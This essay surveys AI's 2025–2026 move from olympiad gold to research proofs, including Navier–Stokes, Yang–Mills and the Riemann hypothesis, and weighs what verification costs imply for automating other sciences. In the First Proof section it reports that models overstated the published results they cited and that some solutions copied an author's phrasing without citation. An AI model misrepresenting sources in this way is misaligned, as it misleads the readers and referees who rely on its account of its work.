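# What AI's move from competition mathematics to research mathematics implies for automating science and AI research

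## Competition problems, research problems and what people infer from them

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which pre-university students attempt six hard problems. In July 2025, AI systems from the companies OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached its gold-medal standard. AI had done very little original mathematics by then. Sixteen months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. People had already used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

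Some people conclude from these results that AI will soon transform physics and biology, or that it will take over AI research (making better AI systems, from ideas and experiments to training and engineering). Others think mathematics is too different from other fields to support either conclusion. Who is right depends partly on how the problems AI could solve in 2025 differ from the ones it solved a year later.

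### Two kinds of problem

A competition problem is self-contained, takes hours, and has a solution that the people who set it already know. A research problem is a question whose answer nobody knows when work on it begins, and it may have no answer within reach. The competition-to-research gap is the difference between how well a system does on competition problems and how well it does on research problems.

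The most visible difference is how long the problems take. An olympiad contestant has about an hour and a half per problem. *Riemann-Bench* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026), a test built by the company Surge AI, contains 25 problems that mathematicians had met in their own research and that routinely took them weeks. Whole research projects take months or years, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), a survey from Stanford's mathematics department. Longer work also brings its own kind of failure, because one wrong lemma (an intermediate result) wastes everything built on it.

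A contestant also knows that a solution exists, which is a large hint. An approach that seems to need a graduate course is probably wrong. A researcher gets no such hint, because the statement may be false or, like the continuum hypothesis (a claim about the sizes of infinite sets), impossible to prove or refute from the standard axioms of mathematics.

Competition and research problems also differ in how much background knowledge they require. The olympiad covers algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory but not even calculus, so a single clever insight is often enough to solve a problem. Research can require theory that only a few specialists know. In interviews that Epoch AI, a research institute, conducted before the 2025 olympiad, the mathematician Terence Tao said that in many research areas the relevant ideas fill perhaps a dozen papers.

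Exam takers are also given the question. Liu describes mathematical research as a loop of discovery, problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application, and an olympiad mainly tests problem solving. The mathematician Kit Yates argues in Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* that the scarce skill is now judging whether a correct result is dull or changes a field.

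Research results are also harder to check than competition answers. Olympiad coordinators know the solution to each problem they grade, but experts may need months to decide whether a long research proof is right. While the research is under way, it is hard to tell whether a partial result is progress.

You can't tell any of this from a problem's statement alone. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of questions, and in January 2026 an OpenAI model produced proofs for several that a public list still showed as open. One of them, number 397, turned out to be a question from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. It had looked like a research problem only because nobody had noticed the answer. The Riemann-Bench problems combine features of both kinds in a different way. They need research-level theory, but each has a single known answer that a program can check.

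### Checking answers and counting attempts

A verifier is whatever checks whether a proposed answer is right. For example, splitting 8,633 into its factors, 89 and 97, takes a while by hand, but multiplying them to check the answer takes seconds. That multiplication is the verifier. In other subjects the verifier may be a test program, a referee or an experiment. General relativity predicted that starlight passing near the Sun would bend by twice the amount a Newtonian estimate gives. The verifier was observation, first during a solar eclipse in 1919 and then over later years, as Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) recounts.

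Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. On paper, the proof that two even numbers add up to an even number takes one line: 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). A Lean version has to define "even", name *m* and *n*, and justify the equation by rules the software recognises. A small piece of code called the kernel then checks the logic for gaps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes Lean as formalistic and hyper-literal, quite unlike the statistical models whose proofs it checks.

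Formalisation is the translation of a statement and its proof into a language such as Lean. For example, "the sum of two even numbers is even" becomes "for all whole numbers *a* and *b*, if *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for some whole *m* and *n*, then there is a whole *k* with *a* + *b* = 2*k*". The translation can go wrong. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone typed "odd numbers" in place of "primes", the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept its proof, but Goldbach's conjecture would remain unproved. In a specification error like this one, an answer passes its check, but the question checked is not the one that was meant. When volunteers certified the Riemann proof, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) listed four criteria, the first being that the formal statement is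 the correct one.

Judging a system's success rate also requires knowing how many problems it was given, including those it failed. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, solved four open Erdős problems in a study that covered 700, a success rate of about 0.6%. A report that mentioned only the four solutions would be accurate but would leave out that rate. At an olympiad, the organisers set six problems and everyone can see which ones a system failed, whereas a company working on open problems chooses which to attempt and may never publish the full list.

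What people contributed also matters. A result is autonomous if people supplied the question but no mathematical or scientific ideas. Liu counts Aletheia's four Erdős solutions as autonomous. The Riemann proof was not, at least by Alpöge's own account in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. He says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, and Claude then supplied key steps.

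### The gap in July 2025

Both companies reported scores of 35 out of 42, with complete solutions to five of the six problems. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's system wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5-hour limit, and that IMO coordinators graded them by the criteria they use for students. A year earlier the company's systems had earned 28 points, a silver-medal score, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days.

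OpenAI's model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions with no tools or internet, according to a post by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The Decoder reported that three former medallists, not the IMO, graded the attempt.

These were real achievements, since only about 8% of contestants win gold, but outsiders could check little besides the answers. The IMO's president said the organisation could not validate the methods, the amount of computing used or whether humans had helped. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, raised a further doubt in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. She wrote that AI models often generate many solutions and submit the one they rate best, which she compared to letting a group of students confer and hand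 in a single paper. She also pointed to a parallel test by the website MathArena, which used commercial models available at the time rather than the unreleased gold-medal systems. None of those models produced a fully correct solution.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, put the distance to research in terms of time. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, he set the hour and a half per olympiad problem against the months or years that good research takes. Was an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly on the horizon? "Obviously not," he wrote. He suspected several obstacles:

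- long context, that is, keeping a large body of material in view at once
- planning over long stretches of work, and staying consistent throughout
- unclear rewards, since little tells a system whether it is getting closer
- a lack of training data

Tao had told Epoch AI that part of the data problem is that mathematicians publish only their best proofs. A model trained on papers therefore sees few failed attempts and learns little about recovering from them. Richard Borcherds, a Fields medallist, guessed in the same interviews that AI would overtake human researchers in about ten years.

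Litt's timescale now looks badly wrong, but he had hedged it by writing that some or all of the obstacles might soon be overcome, or might already have been. He had also described them as many of the same obstacles that keep AI from doing other jobs.

### Three readings of the record

The most sceptical interpretation, the exam reading, is that skill at exams is weak evidence of an ability to make discoveries. Riehl argued this by quoting Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who recalled arriving at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and being "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". Results from Riemann-Bench seemed to confirm it early in 2026. Garre and colleagues ran each model 100 times per problem, with search and coding tools, and the best two averaged 6%, although models of the same generation scored nearly perfectly on some school competitions.

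This reading failed within months as a forecast about mathematics. One can still defend the narrower claim that the olympiad scores did not themselves show that research ability was coming. On that view, a high exam score in chemistry or biology should not count as evidence of an ability to make discoveries there either. Some mathematicians would add that proofs were never the goal of mathematics. *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026) quotes an open letter in which leading mathematicians call problem solving only a tool and proxy for conceptual understanding.

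On one reading, mathematics is a forerunner, and other fields will follow the same course as quickly. Solutions to open problems began to arrive in bulk in September 2026, about 14 months after the olympiad medals. Litt's remark supports this view. If general weaknesses such as poor planning and short memory were holding AI back in mathematics, and AI has overcome them there, then it has presumably overcome them elsewhere too. OpenAI's claim that its olympiad model was general-purpose also supports it, though that is the company's own description, and Google DeepMind gave its system extra training on theorem-proving data, as well as a collection of worked solutions and hints about IMO problems. Liu expects the techniques to carry over to software engineering, the tuning of code for AI chips, and theoretical physics. Borcherds had cited chess as a precedent, where strong players wrongly predicted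 that a lack of understanding would limit computers.

The physicist Adam Frank uses chess to argue the opposite. He says that mathematics, like chess, operates within formal rules, while the rest of science deals with a messy physical world where experiments turn up things nobody could have derived from axioms. On this special-case reading, the gap closed because of features peculiar to mathematics. In the essay *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, the neuroscientist Neuroskeptic (2026) gives a more specific mechanism. Lean let Claude try any number of approaches without ever accepting a false step, and no laboratory offers that kind of certainty about data. Neuroskeptic expects physics to benefit quickly and biology much less, because a shortage of proofs almost never holds biology back.

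Frank's version is too strong. Liu argues that the chess comparison suits competitions but not research, which has no fixed set of moves and no guarantee of a solution. Lean can't be the whole explanation either, since the 2025 medal-winning systems wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. The special-case reading needs only the weaker claim that mathematics offers unusually easy and reliable ways to check an answer, whether or not a system uses Lean on a given problem.

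The readings lead to different expectations in other fields:

| | Theoretical physics | Laboratory biology | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam reading | High marks on graduate-level questions, few new results | High marks on biology tests, no change in the rate of findings | High scores on coding tests, failure on open-ended projects |
| Forerunner reading | Major open problems fall soon after exam scores peak | The same sequence after a delay, including the choice and interpretation of experiments | AI moves from set tasks to whole projects, and the field speeds up |
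| Special-case reading | Fast progress on derivations, no shortcut to learning which theory fits nature | Modest gains, because experiments set the pace | Fast progress where an automatic test scores the result, slow where the answer needs a costly training run or good taste in questions |

Theoretical physics does little to distinguish the forerunner reading from the special-case reading, because AI should do well at the calculations under either one. The useful evidence from physics concerns the steps around the calculation. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, argues that the hardest part of physics is deciding which calculation matters, and gives the example of Robert Laughlin, who explained a strange electrical effect in 1983 by guessing the right form of a solution no computer could have reached directly. Laboratory biology distinguishes the two readings much better. AI research includes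 some tasks that are easy to test and others that are not, so progress on the two should be compared.

### Why one field is not enough

The mathematical record counts heavily against the strong form of the exam reading. It does much less to decide between the other two, and elementary probability shows why. Write *E* for the evidence that the gap closed in mathematics, *F* for the forerunner reading and *S* for the special-case reading. Bayes' rule gives

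P(*F* | *E*) / P(*S* | *E*) = [P(*E* | *F*) / P(*E* | *S*)] × [P(*F*) / P(*S*)]

*E* is likely under both readings, so the first ratio on the right is close to 1, and *E* hardly changes the odds a person gave the two readings beforehand. More theorems of the same kind, even famous ones, do not help much in deciding between them.

Mathematics has several features that help AI. Its answers are easy to check, its raw material is text, it has no physical noise, and AI companies have spent heavily on it. Any of these could be the main reason for AI's progress in mathematics, and a single field that has all of them cannot show which one is. Within mathematics, Liu contrasts combinatorics, which leans on technique, with low-dimensional topology, where some arguments are easier to picture than to write down, and considers it unclear whether ability in one area transfers to another. But every area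 of mathematics settles its questions by proof, so even success in all of them would not show how AI would perform where checking a result requires growing a cell culture for three weeks.

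## What AI systems have proved in mathematics, and how much people supplied

In February 2026 the best AI systems could prove about five of ten lemmas that mathematicians had taken from their own unpublished papers. By late November a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had passed several independent computer checks. For the results in between, AI companies have usually published only some details of the attempts, computing, checking and human help involved.

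### First Proof

First Proof is a project by 11 mathematicians to test whether language models can help with everyday research. For the first round, they chose ten lemmas from their own unreleased papers, so that no model could have read the proofs, and gave anyone a week to prove them. Five of an OpenAI model's proofs appeared correct, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved six, though experts disagreed about one. Each system solved lemmas that the other missed, and together they solved up to eight, at least in part. The best public models had solved only two in the organisers' own tests.

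Nobody supervised these attempts, so it is hard to know how much the models did alone. Google's team claimed that no human had intervened. But the editor's introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes a report that several other submissions looked like the product of week-long dialogues with mathematicians, which the rules forbade. Checking the answers was also harder than the organisers had expected. Models overstated the published results they cited, or made a crucial mistake that was hard to find in a tedious calculation. Litt complained that thousands of pages of garbage had come along with the correct proofs.

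The organisers ran the second round themselves, between March and June 2026. Each contributor supplied a question with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). The team first tried the questions on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and no model solved any of the final ten. It then tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by academic teams. A harness is a program that calls public models many times and combines the answers. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours, with no further human contact. Two or three specialists refereed each anonymised solution as they would a journal submission.

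For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution received a passing grade, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Two more had a solution that might work after substantial repair. No system made real progress on the remaining problem, in metric geometry. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best single system got six or seven basically right.

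The referees' comments are more informative than the score. On a problem about random differential equations, one system impressed the referees with a correct proof that took a different route from the human one. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry, all by adapting the author's earlier proof of a similar theorem, and several of the solutions copied his phrasing and even his labels without citing him. Many of the failed proofs covered routine steps in meticulous detail but gave little on the hardest step.

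The preliminary tests made the exam harder by removing easy questions, but the eight-page limit made it easier by excluding anything that needs a long argument. None of the questions was strictly a research problem, because somebody already had a proof for each one.

### Open problems that a program can check

Epoch AI's collection FrontierMath: Open Problems contains 50 questions that nobody had solved when Epoch selected them. A program can check a proposed answer to each. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows differ in exactly half of their places. The program checks a candidate by comparing its rows. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the pilot set leaned towards combinatorics and number theory because those fields had supplied the most problems that a program could check.

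Epoch AI explains in *About FrontierMath* (2026) that it wanted a stable set of interesting problems to serve as the denominator when counting AI's successes. The set has since changed. In July Epoch AI removed two problems because their checking programs would have missed correct solutions, and another because it was not notable enough. It later dropped one more after losing confidence that a small enough counterexample existed. In June it had also stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website.

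Deciding who solved a problem has been just as awkward. In August a team that had worked with AI solved a problem about M23, a group of about ten million symmetries. One author said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning, so Epoch credited humans. The next day it provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which three people and Claude had found. In September Epoch introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems in which AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously, and suggested counting these as AI solutions when only two categories are used. A collaboration like the M23 one could therefore go from being counted as a human solution to being counted as an AI solution within five weeks.

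### Unit distances and ten results from August

Erdős conjectured that, among *n* points in the plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved this during the company's evaluation of it, and Epoch counts the disproof among AI's significant autonomous contributions. Other mathematicians soon used the result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers, including one that disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, another well-known question connected with Erdős.

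That announcement, from August, presented ten new results in fields from sphere packing to quantum complexity. An early version of GPT-6 Astra had found the arguments, using tokens (the units of text a model produces) that would have cost roughly $2,000 in total at the prices of another OpenAI model. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote a Lean certificate for each argument. OpenAI called the ten a selection and did not say how many problems it had tried. Tao had warned about this in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, describing "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The same article covers a study that did give this number. Tao and three colleagues gave Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve 67 problems in 2025, and it beat the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight.

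### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²**u** + **f**, with ∇·**u** = 0,

where **u** is the velocity, *p* the pressure, *ν* the viscosity (how strongly the fluid resists flowing) and **f** an outside force. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. It accepts any of four statements. Statements A and B are that breakdown never happens when there is no outside force. C and D are that it can happen under a smooth one.

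On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. The hard part is keeping the force smooth. One can choose a flow that blows up, substitute it into the equation and define the force **f** as whatever is left over, but **f** will normally blow up too. OpenAI's system found an inward-spiralling vortex in which the enormous terms cancel so precisely that **f** stays smooth. Whether breakdown can occur without a force remains open, and *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) proposes a way to search for it.

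OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives unusually full figures. About 10,000 agents (copies of the model working at the same time) took 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and checking the Lean version. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) put the computing cost at $6–10 million. OpenAI had its agents try every open Millennium problem, a few other famous problems and some easier ones, using about 300 billion tokens in total.

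Whether the proof counts as autonomous depends on how much weight one gives to management. By OpenAI's account its staff supplied no mathematical ideas, but they did a good deal else:

- They gave different versions of the question to separate groups of agents, so that some tried to prove breakdown and others to rule it out.
- When about 100 agents found a breakdown in the related Euler equations (the case *ν* = 0, here without a force), staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it and gave them the Euler solution.
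- They had another AI tool collect the best insights from each group, and used these to prompt the group that eventually succeeded.

The effort also began with a hint that a solution existed, which olympiad contestants get too. On 1 September OpenAI heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. A team that believes a solution exists has good reason to keep spending. OpenAI later traced the rumour to Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had actually solved a forced version of the Euler problem. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more about his and Alpöge's approach than it admits. OpenAI denies having used their work, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Scientific American reported that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had originally developed the general approach.

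Mathematicians outside the company have confirmed that the Lean code compiles, and few doubt the theorem. However, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team, compares the code with the 166-page paper and finds that the Lean theorems often assume more than the corresponding statements in the paper. For one estimate, the paper's version requires control of four additional derivatives of a certain term (roughly, how smooth it is), while the Lean version requires five. The Lean version is therefore a weaker result and does not certify the estimate in the paper.

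This is less serious than a specification error in the main theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs. But anyone who studies the paper to learn from it is reading an argument that the computer did not check.

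### The October release and its 9% success rate

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. It had given an internal model about 4,000 problems. According to The Indian Express, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. So by OpenAI's account, people supplied little besides the questions. Outsiders can confirm this for only ten of the results, because OpenAI published prompts only for those.

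Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of 9.3%. That figure counts every result as a success, including partial ones. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. They also counted complete Lean certificates for 42%, although Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* put the share with formal proofs at about a third. The success rate therefore depends on what one accepts:

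| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any claimed result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A claimed full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean certificate | about 156 | 3.9% |

Even the solutions counted in the last row were unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, because nobody had established that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics, and some evidence supports this. When the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

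Some of the October proofs also depend on one another, so a mistake in one paper could invalidate several. One of the most important proofs addresses Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The model's answer is no, but its proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed either.

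The success rate depends as much on the choice of problems as on the definition of success. If OpenAI had added 4,000 hopeless questions to its list, the rate would have halved with no change in the model. An average over thousands of problems is also a poor measure of performance on any one kind. The claimed solutions include 90 from a list of 500 problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics. That is at least 18% of the ones tried, about twice the overall rate, so the model's successes were not limited to obscure questions. It might have done better on famous problems because more useful theory surrounds them, or because people have stated them more carefully.

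A failure means only that the model did not solve the problem with that much effort. For example, the Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros that matter of the zeta function, meaning the points where it equals zero, have real part ½. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edge of the surrounding strip. That month, OpenAI's model produced a partial result, proving that none has a real part above 7/8. A full proof from another company followed six weeks later.

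The cost figures need a similar correction. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a result took between 1 and 20 million tokens and cost $100–1,000. If failed attempts used as many tokens as successful ones, each success cost almost 11 times that, because the model tried 4,000 problems to get 372 results. The Navier–Stokes proof was far more expensive, using at least 6,500 times as many tokens as a typical October result. The result about 7/8 was also an exception, since OpenAI said it had not come from the standard procedure.

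### Kakeya, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and Yang–Mills

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Mathematicians had already proved it in up to three dimensions. The conjecture grew out of a puzzle about how little area an infinitely thin needle can sweep out while turning to point in every direction.

Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on what algorithms can do. The hypothesis concerns the problem of deciding whether *n* yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis is that, for some fixed number *δ* > 0, no algorithm can always answer within 2^(*δn*) steps. One of the five papers that built on the unit distance result assumes a stronger form of this hypothesis,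 so if the disproof is right, that paper's assumption is false. OpenAI released its models' output on both problems, and experts could then start working out what the results meant.

The Yang–Mills claim was more contentious. Yang–Mills theory is the mathematical framework behind three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem asks for a proof that the theory exists in a mathematically rigorous form and that it has a mass gap, meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved only existence. It had a natural-language proof by 9 September, according to its announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), and finished the Lean version on 16 October. It then gave the material to five outside physicists and kept the 1,147-page manuscript private.

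On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem, but did not claim to understand the manuscript fully. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, called the proof a very important milestone. He also noted that it builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s, and guessed that the mass gap, where no such groundwork exists, is still far off.

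Peter Woit of Columbia University objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the result does not answer even the existence half of the prize question. The model's proof establishes what is known as weak existence. Roughly, it builds a series of approximations to the theory and shows that some of them must converge to a limit, but reveals little about how the limit behaves. The wording of the official problem statement favours Woit, since it explicitly excludes weak existence unless the solver also proves further properties of the limit. The Lean proof may be sound and still prove less than OpenAI advertised, which Lean could not have detected.

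By late November the physicists had released the full manuscript. According to Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, they were still far from completing their assessments of OpenAI's related claims about quantum chromodynamics (the theory of the strong nuclear force) and a supposed completion of the Standard Model of particle physics.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced his proof on 20 November in a four-page note. His plan built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude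 worked out. Epoch's "human + AI" label would fit this work well.

The final success followed at least one earlier attempt. In August, Anthropic described a request to Claude that did not resolve the hypothesis but produced a new partial result about the zeros as a by-product.

Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines of it, with no readable version. He joked that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure until he explained the joke on 23 November. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* also quotes his admission that the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Two days later his colleague Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), one has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be easier to read, and the other has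 about 76,000.

The outside checks of this proof have been exceptionally thorough. A joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), describes them. The code proves the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, which experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file. Volunteers also wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

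Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of the checks. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, all 175,187 parts of the library had compiled by 22 November, but Lean's standard kernel was still rechecking the whole proof. On 26 November Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo announced that he had finished checking the compact version and found no errors. The proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, but not its extensions to wider families of functions.

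The Navier–Stokes proof is the strangest-looking of the year and also the best checked. Outsiders have compiled its code, and specialists broadly accept the theorem. The main assessment of the Yang–Mills result comes from a group that OpenAI itself assembled. Much of the October release still lacks a formal proof, so readers have to judge those papers in the traditional way.

### Which stages of research the record tests

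The 2026 record is very uneven across the stages of mathematical research, from choosing a question to building a new theory.

People chose almost all the questions. OpenAI took Navier–Stokes from a list that the Clay Institute published in 2000, and Alpöge picked the most famous conjecture in mathematics. The First Proof organisers deliberately did not test question-finding, because they knew of no experiment that could measure whether an AI system produces interesting conjectures. The closest to an exception came in 2025, when five mathematicians had AlphaEvolve search for large values of a quantity connected with shuffling cards. By studying the short program it wrote, the mathematicians discovered enormous higher-dimensional cubes that no one had thought to look for, and it was they who recognised that the cubes mattered.

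People have also done most of the work of stating questions precisely, which is harder than it looks. Epoch had to withdraw problems that specialists had helped formulate, and the dispute over Yang–Mills is about which statement of the problem counts. In the Riemann case, people had already written the formal statement into Mathlib, which is one reason the checks went so fast.

Proving is the stage of mathematical research at which AI systems have been well tested. The evidence comes from several companies and many fields, and includes problems that experts had worked on for decades.

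AI now also does much of the work of checking proofs. Quanta Magazine reports that in September Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. People still decide whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem. This takes little work for the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement is short and familiar, but much more for hundreds of unfamiliar theorems.

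Explanations have lagged behind the proofs. Rubinstein is writing an account of the Riemann proof with help from three AI systems, and by 22 November it was 265 pages long and still missing several steps.

There is little evidence that AI systems have created new mathematical theory. In July Epoch judged that even the most impressive AI contributions had only applied known techniques, and that creating a theory from nothing to solve a problem would be a significant step further. The later results don't clearly change this, since the proofs for Navier–Stokes, Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis all extend approaches that people had begun. The Riemann proof may contain more than that, and the Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to find new ideas in it, but someone has to extract them first.

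### Proofs that people do not yet understand

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. James Maynard of Oxford, who signed it, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own work, said that the paper was not written for humans and did not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones.

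This is a practical complaint as well as a matter of taste. Buckmaster had hoped that a deeper grasp of the equations would yield new tools for studying turbulence and the lift on aircraft wings, but knowing that a breakdown exists doesn't provide them. David Manderscheid, a mathematician at the University of Tennessee, argues more generally in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026) that people can't apply mathematics if they don't know why it works.

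Yet mathematicians themselves made solving famous problems the accepted mark of great research, so it would be strange to decide now that such a proof was never much of a test. Manderscheid concedes that over the past century they came to attach more prestige to the solution and the proof than to the understanding. The Clay Institute offers its prize money for solutions, on conditions that include publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. In 2025, Litt's example of something far beyond AI's reach was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, not a readable exposition of one.

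The demand for understanding is older than the results that prompted the complaint. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which mathematicians published in June 2026, describes proofs as a source of both certainty and understanding. First Proof's organisers wrote in the same month that finding good conjectures and definitions is at least as important as proving things. The two positions are easier to reconcile if solving and understanding are separate achievements. A mathematician who proved a great theorem nearly always understood it, so a prize for the proof rewarded both. AI has now separated them, and the 2026 record is strong evidence about solving but weak evidence about understanding.

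Some of the complaint may be premature. Maynard and Gómez-Serrano spoke within two weeks of the Navier–Stokes announcement. The unit distance disproof also came from an AI model, and within about three months other mathematicians had written at least five papers that built on it. If a year passes without similar work building on the Navier–Stokes proof, the medallists' case will be much stronger.

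## How the cost of checking an answer limits search and training

An AI system that fails nine times out of ten is still useful if its failures are cheap. OpenAI's model failed about that often in the October release, and each failure cost little more than the computing. A failed experiment costs materials and wages and perhaps takes weeks, so a laboratory with the same success rate could run out of money.

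### A model of generate-and-check research

Suppose a system makes many independent attempts at a question, or at many similar questions, and passes each attempt to a verifier. Five quantities describe the process:

- *p*, the probability that an attempt is right
- *g*, the cost of generating an attempt
- *v*, the cost of checking it
- *s*, the probability that the verifier accepts a right answer
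- *f*, the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer

Each attempt costs *g* + *v*, whether or not it succeeds. Out of *N* attempts, about *Np* are right, and the verifier accepts *Nps* of those. Dividing the total cost, *N*(*g* + *v*), by the number of accepted true answers gives

cost per accepted true answer = (*g* + *v*) / (*ps*).

The verifier also accepts some wrong answers, about *N*(1 − *p*)*f* of them, so

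share of accepted answers that are true = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

This example compares a proof that a computer checks in ten seconds with an experiment that takes three weeks. Suppose that in both cases one attempt in a thousand is right and each attempt costs $1 to generate. These inputs and the others below are invented, although many researchers do design experiments to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

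| | Proof | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a check, *v* | $0.01 | $2,000 |
| Right answers accepted, *s* | 100% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted, *f* | 0% | 5% |
| Cost per accepted true answer | $1,010 | $2.5 million |
| Share of accepted answers that are true | 100% | 1.6% |
| Average checking time, one at a time | 2.8 hours | 72 years |

A true answer costs the laboratory about 2,500 times as much and comes with 62 false ones. Running 100 experiments at once would cut the 72 years to about nine months, but only if no experiment depends on another's result.

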